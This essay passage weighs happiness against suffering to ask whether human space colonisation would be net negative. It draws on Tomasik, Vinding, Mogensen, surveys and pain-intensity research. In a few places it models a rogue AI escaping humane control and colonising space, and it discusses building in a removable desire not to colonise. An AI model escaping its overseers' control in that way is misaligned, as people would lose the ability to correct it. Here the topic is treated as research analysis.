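Human expansion into space could be bad on balance and still be better than what would happen without it. Tomasik tests this with scores that count only suffering, giving −0.5 to colonisation guided by humane values and −1 to colonisation by aliens. Colonisation from Earth also scores −1 if it escapes humane control because of competition or a rogue AI. Q is the probability of that loss of control, and P is the probability that aliens would colonise the region if nobody from Earth did.

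- Expected score if Earth colonises: −1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q)
- Expected score if it doesn't: −1 × P

At Q = 0.5, the first comes to −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75. Earth's colonisation is better if −0.75 is greater than −P, so P must be above 0.75. Tomasik thinks it would be hard to justify such a high probability of aliens. He also suspects that 0.5 is too low for Q, given how often power has changed hands on Earth. At Q = 0.8, P would have to be above 0.9.

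He then gives colonisation by a rogue AI its own score, H, and assumes that aliens are just as likely to lose control to one. Earth's colonisation now scores H × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q), and the alternative scores P × (H × Q − 1 × (1 − Q)). At Q = 0.5, multiplying both by two shows that Earth's colonisation is better if

H − 0.5 > P × (H − 1).

H − 1 is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

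P > (H − 0.5) / (H − 1).

| H, the score if a rogue AI colonises | Expected score if Earth colonises | Expected score if aliens colonise | P must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| −10 | −5.25 | −5.5 | 0.95 |
| −100 | −50.25 | −50.5 | 0.995 |

The threshold rises as the harm from a rogue AI grows because both sides are equally likely to produce one. The advantage of humane humans stays at 0.25, and colonising means accepting the risk of a rogue AI for certain instead of with probability P.

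The scores are also based on the assumption that aliens would get as much out of the region as we would, but they would arrive later, after some of the stars' fuel had burned away. If they lost a tenth of the resources to the delay, they would score −0.9 instead of −1, and the threshold in Tomasik's first calculation would rise from 0.75 to 0.83. Humane colonists, though, might score much better than −0.5. If they caused no suffering at all, the threshold would fall to 0.5, the chance that they lose control.

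### Humanity could lower the total

Magnus Vinding makes a broader version of this point in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*. People who worry about s-risks usually consider only how much suffering humanity might cause. He argues that they should also consider how much it might prevent, above all by occupying space that a worse civilisation would otherwise have taken. Human civilisation could therefore either increase or reduce total suffering.

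Tomasik's scores give a simple distribution of this kind. The table uses Q = 0.5 and a 60% chance that aliens would otherwise come.

| Would aliens otherwise come? | Do humane values keep control? | Probability | Effect of Earth's colonisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30% | +0.5 |
| Yes | No | 30% | 0 |
| No | Yes | 20% | −0.5 |
| No | No | 20% | −1 |

Humanity lowers total suffering in 30% of cases, makes no difference in another 30% and raises it in 40%. The average effect is −0.15. Vinding also expects the potential increase in suffering to be larger than the potential reduction, mainly because humanity may be alone in the universe.

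Vinding suggests estimating how much suffering humanity would cause by treating it as a random member of a group of N civilisations that together cause an amount S, which makes its expected share S/N. This average hides a lot of variation. Similarly, a random person probably adds to the suffering of farmed animals by eating meat, but some people reduce it by campaigning and a few sadists increase it greatly. Vinding thinks we know too little about other civilisations to place ours far from the average.

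He concludes that the safest projects are those that both reduce the harm humans might do and make humans more likely to be better than any civilisation that would otherwise colonise space. Improving values and increasing cooperation do both. Preventing extinction may keep a worse civilisation from colonising space, but it also makes human-caused s-risks more likely.

### Would anyone else come?

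So far there is no sign of another civilisation spreading through space. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculated how rare self-copying probes and similar technologies must be. Technologies that spread at a tenth of the speed of light and began to appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would fill half the universe by today if they arose more often than about once per million galaxies. At close to the speed of light, once per billion galaxies would be enough.

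That doesn't rule out later arrivals. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that life had to pass several very improbable "hard steps" to reach our level. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should then appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for very long. They explain our early arrival by proposing "loud" civilisations, which expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers from evolving there, so any civilisation that evolves independently has to do so before the space fills up. They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If these estimates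 are right, P is high.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) challenges the model that Hanson and colleagues start from. It proposes that there were no hard steps, and that humans appeared when they did because Earth's environment only gradually became suitable. If so, beings like us may be likely wherever conditions allow. That would make other civilisations more probable, but it would also remove the puzzle that Hanson and colleagues' loud civilisations were meant to solve.

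Our failure to detect other civilisations doesn't settle whether they exist, either. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites a survey that looked for galaxies giving off large amounts of waste heat and found no obvious case of one dominated by a civilisation. But the paper suggests that machine industry could spread without being easy to see. Radio silence is even weaker evidence. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) simulated the chance that Earth would have received a signal in its roughly 65 years of listening. The median was under 42% even with many habitable planets, and under 6% if planets usually take as long as Earth did to produce a technological species. If you put the chance that we have such neighbours at 50%, and a signal had only a 6% chance of reaching us, silence would lower your estimate only to about 48%.

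*Other Civilizations Would Claim 84% of Our Cosmic Resources* uses such models to estimate how much of what humanity would have settled would go to other civilisations if humanity never expanded. The best guess is 84%, and a more conservative model gives 64%. With Tomasik's first set of scores, and treating these shares as values of P, Earth's colonisation is better if the chance of losing control is below 68% for the 84% estimate, or below 28% for the 64% estimate.

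Both figures depend on the disputed view that, when making a decision, you should count what your choice implies about exact copies of you elsewhere in a very large universe, as well as what you cause. Someone who counts only what they cause should give most weight to the possibility that we are alone, because human expansion would gain the most resources in that case. On that view, the claim that others would take our share is mostly wrong. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, thinks it more likely than not that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

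Another intelligent species could also evolve on Earth if humans died out, because the planet should remain habitable for another one to two billion years. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a comment in which MacAskill says one could reasonably put the chance of such a species evolving at 90%, and the chance that aliens would settle the same solar systems at 90% too. If the two were independent, the chance that nobody would replace us would be 1%. But a rogue AI that killed everyone might colonise space itself before another species could evolve.

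It is hard to say whether any of these replacements would be worse than us. Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilisation, because we are unusually kind for animals, but he notes that people everywhere prefer the morals they grew up with. A species descended from bonobos might be more compassionate than we are, while one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales might be much less so. DiGiovanni points out that humans are our only example of a species that might colonise space, and that our record includes factory farming and genocide. Human colonists might also cause more of what we recognise as suffering, because the minds they built would be more like ours.

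*Longtermist implications* proposes that, until we find good reason to think otherwise, we should expect other civilisations to do about as well as ours with the same resources. If they would also settle most of the space humanity left unclaimed, whether humanity expands matters much less than how it behaves when it does. One suggestion that follows is to give early AI systems a desire not to colonise space, which people could remove once they trusted the systems. This would make a rogue AI less likely to spread, but only if the desire survived whatever had gone wrong with the AI's other goals.

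## How the intensity of suffering is measured against happiness

Most of the estimates above add one being's happiness to another's suffering, as if both were measured in the same units. Southan's *Summary*, an outline of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, separates the question of how much happiness and suffering there is from the question of how heavily each should count. The formula with N relies on the same distinction, so it works only if people can measure the amounts without first deciding how much they matter.

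### What the sums require

Knutsson (2016) describes what adding up happiness and suffering requires. You have to be able to say, for example, that Ann's suffering is about twice the size of Ben's happiness and that Chloe and Diana are each as happy as Ben, so the four of them total −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +1. The figures can be rough, and multiplying all of them by ten changes nothing. But happiness and suffering must be measured on a single scale that has a true zero and is the same for everyone. Ranking experiences from worst to best isn't enough, because you can't add ranks.

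Economics textbooks generally deny that anyone can measure feelings this well. Ng, who thinks it can be done, says the same doubt is very common among the psychologists and sociologists who study happiness. One reason for doubt is that happiness and suffering may be too different to compare. Comparing joy with agony may make as little sense as saying that a person has close friends to five times the extent that others are deceiving him. Brain scans wouldn't help, since someone would first have to decide which state of Ann's brain is twice as bad as a given state of Ben's is good.

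In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the best-known candidate for a natural unit, the smallest step in pleasure or displeasure that a person can notice. If Ann is 40 steps below neutral and Ben is 20 above, her suffering is twice his happiness. But a person who notices more steps may just be better at telling feelings apart. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defends a refined version of the idea, accepts that people with finer sensibility count for more. That is harder to accept for digital minds, because an engineer could design one to notice a million steps between neutral and a mild ache. There is also no way to count the steps for an animal such as an antelope being eaten alive.

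### One set of facts in two sets of units

Without a natural unit of intensity, "suffering is more intense" and "suffering counts for more" can be two descriptions of the same opinion. Knutsson (2016) makes this point in a second essay, on what it means to give suffering extra weight. His example has six people, but two are enough. Ann is so depressed that she is about to kill herself, and Fred has just made the scientific discovery he worked towards all his life. Two forecasters agree on every detail of how Ann and Fred feel, and that it takes three people like Fred to make up for one like Ann. One forecaster could still say that Ann's suffering is more intense than Fred's happiness, and the other that it counts for more.

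| | Ann's suffering | Each Fred's happiness | N | One Ann and three Freds | Happiness divided by suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 − 1 × 3 = 0 | 1 |
| Second forecaster | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 − 3 × 1 = 0 | 3 |

Two forecasters might compare Ann's suffering with Fred's joy. The first says that the suffering is three times as intense, and gives equal weight to suffering and joy of the same intensity. The second says that the two are equally intense but that suffering matters three times as much. The first sounds like a classical utilitarian and the second sounds suffering-focused, and they report different ratios of happiness to suffering, but they would always make the same choices. Their disagreement is substantive only if there is a fact about whether Ann's suffering and Fred's joy are equally intense.

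Some philosophers have treated the need for a neutral unit to compare suffering and happiness as a problem for people who give suffering extra weight. Knutsson replies that it is just as much a problem for people who give the two equal weight, since they also need such a unit.

This is why Althaus and Gloor wanted every ratio of happiness to suffering to come with a stated exchange rate. The rate in their Center on Long-Term Risk paper counts extreme happiness and extreme suffering about equally, but leaves open what extreme happiness is. One reader might pair suicidal depression with Fred's discovery. Another might pair it with a heroin rush, or with a joy that no human has ever felt, and would then count ordinary good lives for much less. Althaus later wrote, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, that there are probably no objective units, so anyone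 who gives a value for N should say which good and bad experiences it compares.

Knutsson concludes that many disputes about whether the future is net negative are mostly disputes about values. That may be right about the final balance, but plenty of factual disagreement remains. For example, two people who agree on how many Freds balance one Ann can still disagree about how many Anns there will be.

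### Asking people to trade

If there is no natural exchange rate between suffering and happiness, you can ask people which trade-offs they would accept. The simplest questions are about trade-offs within one life. Derek Parfit suggested that a pleasure is greater than a pain if you have reason to choose both over neither, as when a climber puts up with intense cold for the view from the summit. By varying the cold or the view, you could find the point at which the climber is indifferent between having both and having neither.

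A climber may weigh suffering against happiness differently on the summit than in a warm hut, and he has no neutral standpoint from which to settle which judgement was right. Comparisons between people have the same problem, since nobody lives both lives. Few people have felt the extremes that matter most in forecasts of the future.

Choices between populations avoid some of this by asking for a moral judgment directly. Althaus proposes asking how many people a utopia would need before you would create it along with 100 people in extreme suffering. He expects the answers to change if the question says "preserve" instead of "create", and many people to make up a number on the spot. He still prefers basing a decision on made-up numbers to making up the decision itself. He suggests asking the same people thirty such questions to see whether those who give high numbers on some also give high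 numbers on the others. If they don't, people may not have a general exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

Early attempts to compare the intensity of suffering and happiness gave extreme answers. The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and the lowest number of minutes of pleasure anyone would accept was 800. When the pleasure was instead spread across many people, at one minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. But pressing the button also means hurting someone, which many people think is wrong even when the overall result is better.

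### What 5,776 Americans said

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Three of them measured how much happiness people require to offset suffering. Participants said what percentage of a world of 1,000 people would have to be happy, with the rest unhappy, for it to be better that the world existed. Some instead said what percentage of the time everyone would have to be happy. The last column converts the average percentage into the number of happy people, or happy hours, for each unhappy one.

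| Experiment | Comparison | Average share of happiness required | Happy for each unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (474 people) | Feeling like falling in love, against feeling like being tortured | 76% of people, or 75% of time | 3 |
| Second (356 people) | Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| | Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| | Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
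| | Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Third (278 people) | Mild and exactly equally intense | 62% of people, or 60% of time | 1.5 to 1.6 |

The first result is ambiguous in the same way as the Ann and Fred case. Participants may have thought that suffering matters more, or only that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in the third experiment. They told participants that anyone in the hypothetical world who had one hour of each experience would find the two hours together exactly neutral, and excluded the four people who wouldn't accept this. The remaining participants still asked for about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering.

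A definition of "equally intense" that uses the judgment of the people who have the experiences is better than most. It also makes the average answer rather strange, because the average participant would call a world bad if everyone in it were happy 55% of the time, even though each of those people would think their own life good. Caviola and colleagues say this is not a contradiction, because people's moral judgments can differ from the preferences of those affected.

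Participants in the third experiment were also more divided than their average answer shows. Their most common answer was 51%, and 37% of them said 50% or 51%, as someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should. In the second experiment, which described intensity less precisely, only about 20% gave those answers for mild happiness and suffering. So some of the apparent extra weight on suffering probably came from people imagining it as more intense than the happiness.

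The second experiment also gives a reason not to turn these answers into a value of N. Its scale ran from −100 to +100, with −1 and +1 standing for very mild feelings. If participants had counted in those units and weighed happiness and suffering equally, they would have needed only about 1% of people to be extremely happy in a world where everyone else suffered mildly. They asked for 62%, which works out at about 160 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. For mild happiness against extreme suffering, their answer works out at about 0.05 units. Reading "mild" as 10 narrows the range to between 0.5 and 16, which is still far too wide for one exchange rate. Participants took intensity into account, but they clearly didn't weigh feelings in proportion to it.

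Another experiment was closer to the case of space settlement because it asked about creating people. Its 157 participants judged that adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million neutral people made it better by about as much as adding one extremely unhappy person made it worse. Caviola and colleagues had expected the unhappy person to count for more, but the seven-point scale, from "much worse" to "much better", may have been too coarse to show such a difference. An earlier pilot survey for the project asked 172 people how many generally happy people a new world would need to make up for 10 who generally suffer. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each person who suffers.

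Caviola and colleagues found the extra weight on suffering in all three of the experiments in the table, but the participants were all Americans recruited online, so replications by other teams and in other countries would be more informative. The studies give reasonable evidence that many people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness and that a large minority don't, but they don't show whether the right weight for a forecast is 1.5, 3 or 100.

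### Hours of pain, by category

A third method is used by the Welfare Footprint Institute, which studies farmed animals. It sorts pain into four categories (annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating) and estimates how many hours an animal spends in each. These estimates don't depend on an exchange rate, but combining them into a single total requires deciding how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of excruciating pain.

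Medical researchers who add up pain of different intensities often choose small weights. In *Impact of galcanezumab on total pain burden*, an analysis of trials of a migraine drug, an hour of moderate pain counts as two hours of mild pain, and an hour of severe pain counts as three hours of mild pain. Other weights made little difference to the findings, which is reassuring about the drug, but a treatment that reduces every category of pain will look good with any weights. The weights matter when one option involves less mild pain but more severe pain than the other.

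Cluster headache shows how much the weight given to intense pain can matter. It causes attacks of one-sided pain around the eye that last from 15 minutes to 3 hours and can come eight times a day. According to the clinical guideline *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, people have described the pain as worse than childbirth or a gunshot wound, and 55% of patients have considered suicide because of it. Qualia Research Institute's *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* estimates that patients worldwide spend about 74,200 person-years in attacks each year, including about 13,600 (18%) with pain rated at least 9 out of 10. These worst hours make up 69% of the total burden if each counts as much as 10 hours of less intense pain, and over 99% if each counts as much as 1,000.

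### Are the worst pains hundreds of times worse?

The institute, a small research group that studies consciousness, has argued for the larger weights. Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, proposed that each extra point on a rating out of 10 multiplies the intensity instead of adding to it. A 10 is about 100 times as intense as a 1 if each point multiplies intensity by 1.67, and a billion times as intense if each point multiplies it by 10.

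In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose a testable claim that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. The rival view is that the range is no more than about tenfold, or that experiences beyond that range are too rare to matter.

Besides descriptions of cluster headache, the main evidence is a pilot survey of 97 adults, who compared their most intense pains and pleasures with their second most intense. More than half said the top experience was at least twice as intense as the next. Over 85% described a bigger gap than their ratings out of 10 implied. If each experience in a ranking were half as intense as the one above it, the first would be more than 100 times as intense as the eighth.

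But the survey doesn't show that the halving continues down the list. The gap between the top two memories is also better evidence of how thinly spread intense experiences are than of how intense they can get. If ten memories were spread evenly over a range starting at zero, the strongest would be on average about an eighth more intense than the next, whether the range ran to 10 or to a million. An answer of "twice" suggests a few experiences far above the rest, which fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence for a factor of 100. People may also use "twice as intense" to mean "much worse", which would bring back the problem of Ann and Fred.

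Suicidal thoughts are stronger evidence that cluster headache is terrible, because they involve a choice with high stakes. But they don't show how intense a single hour of pain is, since patients also face years of further attacks.

The main critics are researchers who study happiness surveys. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute argues that people use a 0–10 scale in even steps by default, because most scales they encounter work that way and even steps make their answers easiest to understand. In a pilot study by Samuelsson and colleagues, 56% of participants said they did this, and average answers on an 11-point scale lined up evenly with answers on a 10,001-point one. The Oxford working paper *A Happy Probability* (2024) adds that a scale can be useful without perfectly even steps, so what matters in practice is how close to even they are.

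Both sides could be right about different parts of the scale. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that ratings rise in fairly even steps up to about 8, and that the top few points cover a much wider range of intensity. The happiness surveys mostly ask about life satisfaction, and few respondents are in agony. This reading seems the most plausible given the evidence so far, but the evidence is thinnest above 8, where the worst futures would fall.

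### Two futures that change places

In this invented example, two futures contain the same amount of ordinary happiness, measured in trillions of hours, but different mixtures of pain. An hour of happiness and an hour of mild pain each count as 1 unit, and N is 1.

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary happiness | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mild pain | 200 | 50 |
| Worst pain | 0 | 1 |
| Balance if an hour of the worst pain counts as 10 | +800 | 1,000 − 50 − 10 = +940 |
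| Balance if it counts as 1,000 | +800 | 1,000 − 50 − 1,000 = −50 |

Future B is better than A at a weight of 10, equally good at 150, and worse at 1,000, where it is also net negative. The two bottom rows use the same forecast, and if 1,000 is a fact about intensity, neither gives suffering extra moral weight. Someone who thinks the worst pain is only 10 times as intense, but that each unit of it matters 100 times as much, would get the same −50.

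The 3 to 1 ratio in the first Caviola experiment came from comparing love with torture, so it may already include the greater intensity of torture. A forecaster who counts torture at 1,000 units an hour and then triples it may be counting that intensity twice.

The hypothesis also applies to pleasure. Suppose that one trillion of the happy hours in each future are as far above ordinary happiness as the worst pain is above mild pain. At a weight of 1,000, Future A then totals 999 + 1,000 − 200 = +1,799, and Future B totals 999 + 1,000 − 50 − 1,000 = +949. B is still worse than A, but it is no longer net negative. A wide range of intensity therefore favours pessimism only if the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, or more common.

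## Views on which happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering

The weight given to the worst pains can change whether a forecast is net positive or net negative only if some amount of happiness can make up for those pains. Some writers think no amount can, so on their views a future in which even a tiny minority suffers this badly is net negative. They therefore don't need to show that suffering will be common.

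### The astronomical atrocity problem

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, describes a future with 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy. The other 10^24 people, more than a hundred trillion for each person alive today, live in extreme suffering. Vinding asks whether anything could justify creating their lives, and calls this the astronomical atrocity problem. He compares it to the problem of evil, the question of why a benevolent god would permit suffering. Benevolent space settlers would likewise have to explain why they permitted far more suffering than Earth has ever contained.

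An optimist can answer that a hundred million people are happy for each one who suffers. Vinding thinks this answer extrapolates too easily from mild discomforts to agony, and from trade-offs within one life to trade-offs between people. It also assumes that happiness keeps its full value at any scale.

Suppose instead that the value of happiness grows with the 0.7 power of the number of happy people, so ten times as many are only about five times as valuable, while the badness of suffering grows in direct proportion to the number of people suffering. Suppose too that one person suffers for every ten billion who are happy, and that a single happy life is as good as a suffering life is bad. On a planet with ten billion happy people, the happiness is worth 10 million units and the suffering subtracts 1. In a civilisation with 10^35 happy people, the happiness is worth about 3 × 10^24 units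 and the suffering subtracts 10^25. The civilisation is therefore bad overall, even though the planet is good overall and has the same proportion of people suffering.

The doubtful step in the argument is the assumption that additional happiness matters less the more happiness there already is. A tenth slice of cake gives less pleasure than the first, but the ten-billionth happy person enjoys life as much as anyone else.

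### Three arguments for treating suffering differently

One of Vinding's arguments is that suffering is urgent in a way that a lack of happiness isn't. Vinding's example is a supply of pills that could either give untroubled people a day of the greatest happiness or bring the same number of people from equally intense suffering up to neutral. Vinding thinks it highly plausible that the pills should go to the people who are suffering, because they badly want their condition to end and the untroubled people have nothing to complain of.

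Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* argues that a lack of happiness is not a problem for people who never exist, since nobody is there to miss it. In a case that Vinding borrows from Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino, you can fly either to a planet where 1,000 beings live in misery and help them, or to an empty planet where you could create a million happy beings. Many people would help the 1,000, but so would someone who thought happiness could make up for suffering, if they required more than 1,000 happy beings to make up for each miserable one. Choices like these support giving priority to suffering, but they don't show that happiness counts for nothing against it.

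Another argument is that happiness and suffering are not opposite ends of one scale. Being 50 metres under water is in one sense the opposite of being 50 metres above it, but lifting one person into the air does not help another who is drowning. Vinding also cites research in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that pleasure and pain depend on partly separate processes, though he notes that some painkillers dull both.

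This undermines the assumption that an exchange rate of one between happiness and suffering is the natural default. It doesn't show that there is no exchange rate, because people often trade things that have little in common, such as money and free time.

In his third argument, Vinding considers an offer of ten years of the greatest possible bliss in return for some period of the worst possible suffering. He thinks many people would refuse outright, and that hardly anyone would accept more than a day of the suffering. Even someone who accepted a full day would be asking for 3,650 days of bliss for each day of suffering. At that rate, the future with 10^32 people would still be good, because it has a hundred million happy people for each one who suffers.

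Vinding bases his negative verdict on what people think while they are suffering. Some people in agony have judged that nothing could make up for it, and he asks what entitles anyone more comfortable to overrule them. But a person in agony is no more neutral than Parfit's climber on the summit. Someone in ecstasy might say their experience is worth any amount of suffering, and few people would treat that as final. Treating the sufferer's judgment as final is a moral choice that the experience of suffering doesn't settle.

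The sufferer's judgement is harder to dismiss when other people get the happiness. Vinding (2023), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, gives the example of a crowd in the Colosseum that enjoys watching one person being tortured. If enough pleasure could always outweigh suffering, a large enough crowd would justify the torture. The psychologist Richard Ryder therefore thinks that pleasure can make up for pain within one life, but that one person's pleasure can't make up for another's pain. The philosopher Clark Wolf thinks that happiness is good in itself but can't cancel suffering.

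Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* prompts the same intuition. The happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery in a basement, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022), then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, doubts that this reaction is about how good the city is. He suggests that readers object to using the child as a means to other people's happiness. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her, but rescuing her would destroy the city. In this case, he loses the sense that the city's happiness can't justify leaving her there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, who discussed an earlier version of the story, reports that he still has it.

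### Four verdicts on one future

These views differ widely on Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk, which has 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. The table is based on assuming that the unhappy beings suffer extremely and that a happy life contains as much happiness as an unhappy one contains suffering.

| Position | What counts | Verdict compared with an empty universe |
|---|---|---|
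| Exchange rate of 1,000 | Happiness and suffering, with suffering weighted 1,000 times as heavily | Extremely good: 10^35 − 10^28 |
| Lexical threshold | Happiness and suffering, but no happiness makes up for suffering beyond a certain point | Net negative if even one being is beyond that point |
| Negative utilitarianism | Only suffering | Net negative, and no better than if the happy beings didn't exist |
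| Wider views on which only bads count | Suffering, or other bads such as unmet needs and frustrated wishes | Net negative, and any troubles in the happy lives make it worse |

With an ordinary exchange rate between happiness and suffering, this future is bad overall only if the rate is above ten billion. Surveys have mostly found rates between 1.5 and 100. On the other three positions, the verdict stays the same even if there will be a hundred times as many happy beings. Forecasts still matter to people who hold these positions, because they consider a future with 10^25 suffering beings better than one with 10^26.

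Negative utilitarianism belongs to the wider family in the bottom row. Ajantaival (2021) calls these views minimalist in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* because their only standard is "the less this, the better". Depending on the view, "this" can be suffering, craving, unmet needs or frustrated preferences, and the choice can matter a great deal. The philosopher Christoph Fehige, whom Knutsson (2024) quotes, compares a satisfied life to a full barrel of water, which can lose a glass but can't become more than full. On this view, a life with one frustrated wish is slightly worse than no life.

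Suppose that each of the 10^35 happy beings has one frustrated wish, and that a life of extreme suffering is as bad as a million frustrated wishes. The suffering lives are then together as bad as 10^31 frustrated wishes, and the happy lives contribute 10,000 times as much badness. Someone who added up harms this way would worry more about the happy majority than about the suffering minority.

Minimalist views imply that no life could be better than never existing, which many people find absurd. Ajantaival replies that they imply this only for a life cut off from everyone else. A nurse's life can be very good on these views because it relieves other people's suffering. He suggests testing the intuition by imagining a sealed box that affects nothing outside it and asking whether its contents could make the world better.

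That defence is reasonable for individual lives, but it doesn't extend to the future as a whole. If humanity is alone, its whole future is such a box, because all the suffering it relieves is inside the box. That future can at best be neutral compared with an empty universe, though it can be better than a future with more suffering, such as one in which a crueller civilisation takes the same space.

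### Mogensen's argument

Vinding appeals mostly to what extreme suffering is like. Mogensen instead derives a lexical threshold from assumptions that many people who aren't especially worried about suffering accept. His threshold applies to whole lives, and he concludes that some kind of tortured life is so bad that adding even one such life to a population makes things worse, however many wonderful lives you add with it.

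He needs five premises:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Separability.** People who exist in both of the outcomes you are comparing, with the same welfare in each, make no difference to which outcome is better.
4. **Torture is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.** Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
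5. **Bad lives can always tip the balance.** However many good lives you add to a population, adding enough bad lives with them makes things worse overall, even if each of the bad lives is only slightly bad.

The fourth premise rules out the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In the 1980s Derek Parfit pointed out that if you simply add up welfare, ten billion excellent lives are worse than a large enough number of lives barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding up welfare also leads to the reverse version, in which a large enough number of slightly bad lives is worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Many people find that at least as hard to accept.

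The argument first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. It assumes that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. You could then replace the tortured lives one at a time, each with a million slightly bad lives, and by separability no replacement would be an improvement. After ten billion replacements you would have 10^16 slightly bad lives, and by transitivity these would be no better than the ten billion tortured lives, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to any number in place of a million, so by completeness one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

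Suppose we add any number of wonderful lives to any population. By the fifth premise, also adding some number of slightly bad lives, say a trillion, would make the result worse than the original population. One tortured life is worse than those trillion lives, so adding it instead would make the result worse still. Therefore, no number of wonderful lives can make up for one tortured life.

### Which premises critics can deny

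A few philosophers deny transitivity, but Mogensen says he can't take that view seriously. Denying separability has odd results. For example, as Parfit observed, the value of having a child today could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Anyone who thinks that happiness loses value as the number of happy people grows has to accept something similar.

Denying completeness is more plausible, since some populations may be too different to rank. But the remaining premises still imply that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can make up for. If that number is ten billion, the future with 10^25 suffering beings contains a million billion times as many. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate of 10^28 expected future people. The expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life were less than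 one in 10^18.

Critics can also accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as classical utilitarians already do. Some philosophers say they don't find it repugnant, and Mogensen suggests that his argument is a reason to be more tolerant of it. Critics can instead reject both the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and the fourth premise by saying that the two populations can't be ranked. But Mogensen shows that it would then be no worse for all sentient life to end at once than to continue, if enough tortured lives lay ahead.

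The remaining option is to deny that enough bad lives can always outweigh good ones. Lexical total utilitarianism gives each life two scores, one for what is deeply important, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for minor pleasures and pains. The minor score matters only when the deep scores are equal. Slightly bad lives have a deep score of zero, so no number of them can outweigh one life that is deeply good.

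This also allows flourishing lives to make up for torture. If a tortured life scores −1,000 on the deep scale and a flourishing one scores +1, the future with 10^35 flourishing beings is overwhelmingly good.

The drawback is that one flourishing life could justify creating trillions of slightly bad ones. But Mogensen points out that this implication might help with the problem of animal numbers. The short lives of most wild animals, and perhaps those of chickens raised for meat, may be only slightly bad. If so, the best human lives would outweigh all these animal lives together, even if there were far more of them.

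Mogensen doesn't endorse the threshold and says he finds some ways of avoiding it just as interesting. His argument shows that moderate people can't dismiss the threshold without giving up something they probably believe. The argument gives classical utilitarians little reason to change their view, since they accepted the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion long ago.

### The sequence of small steps

The standard objection to thresholds starts by dividing the range between agony and a mild headache into, say, 100 small steps. At each step, ten people having the slightly milder pain seems worse than one person having the slightly stronger one. By transitivity, 10^100 mild headaches are worse than one case of agony. If enough happiness could make up for all those headaches, it could make up for the agony too.

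Anyone who believes in a threshold has to say that, at some level of severity, one person's pain is worse than slightly milder pain in any number of people. Toby Ord raised this objection in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He found it hard to believe that happiness could make up for a certain amount of suffering but not for that amount plus a pinprick.

One reply is that the threshold marks a real change. Vinding mentions views that place it where the sufferer finds the pain unbearable and thinks that nothing could make up for it. A small increase in pain can be enough to bring someone to that judgment. The critic can accept this but deny that the badness of the pain also changes suddenly, because the person wasn't much better off a moment earlier.

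Another reply is that some neighbouring steps in the middle have no clear ranking. This blocks the argument by rejecting completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked.

The objection also applies to many people who have never heard of suffering-focused ethics. Anyone who thinks that no number of headaches is as bad as a lifetime of torture has to reject one of the steps. Similarly, Mogensen sets aside the general objections to lexical views because his fourth premise is itself lexical.

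### The empty world

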